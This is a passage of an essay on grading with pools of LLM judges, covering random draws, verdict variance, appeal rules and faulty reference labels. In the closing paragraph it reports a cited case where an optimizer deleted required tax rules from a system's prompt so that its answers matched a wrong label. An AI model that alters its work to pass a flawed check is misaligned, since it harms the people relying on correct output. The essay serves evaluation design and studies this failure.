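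This is more serious for some checks than for others. Knowing which phrases a filter blocks makes it easy to write around them, but knowing that a program will compare a sum with the correct total doesn't help anyone submit a wrong sum. Fixed checks are therefore strongest where passing means doing what the designer wants. For qualities that no exact rule captures, judges are more useful, whether or not they are drawn at random.

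### Identical work, different verdicts

Suppose three of the four judges in a pool would accept an essay, and two students each submit it. If the program randomly draws a judge separately for each student, they will get different verdicts 37.5 percent of the time. Both had the same chance of passing, but the one who failed may not find that fair. If the program instead draws one judge per question and uses it for every student, both get the same verdict, though that verdict may be wrong.

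A single fixed judge avoids the lottery, but if it is the strict one, it rejects every essay of this kind, which is unfair to the same writers each time. A fixed judge can also treat identical work differently, as Yorke's reruns show. Most of the changes involved close calls. About 43 percent of prompts that the judge had scored as an exact tie changed outcome on a rerun, compared with around 5 percent of those with the clearest results. A designer could therefore accept one judge's verdict when it is clear and ask the whole pool when it is close.

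A useful explanation of an essay's score names the criteria that counted and points to the passages that failed them. Telling a student that the draw assigned a strict judge may be accurate, but it gives the student no information about the essay. The judge's written reasons may not be the real ones, either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* points out that a judge that has to give its score first then writes a justification for whatever score it chose. Asking for the reasons first avoids this problem, though it doesn't prove that they determined the score.

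### Appeals

If an appeal means a new draw, it creates the retry problem, because only people who lost will appeal. A bad answer that one judge in four accepts passes 25 percent of the time without an appeal, 44 percent with one appeal allowed and 68 percent with up to three.

An appeal should therefore go to the whole pool, and the majority's verdict should be final. The bad answer's chance of passing then stays at 25 percent, because the majority would reject it on appeal. A good answer that three of the four judges accept passes 75 percent of the time on the first draw and always passes on appeal. Nobody appeals a mistaken acceptance, so the operator should also send a random sample of accepted answers to the whole pool.

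Adding judges doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a data-processing error that labeled some faulty contracts as compliant. One of these contracts lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system under test correctly reported this, but the judge marked the report wrong because it contradicted the label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt so that the system's answers would match the label. Every judge in a pool would have received the same label, so an appeals process has to let people challenge the reference answer and the rubric as well as the judge.
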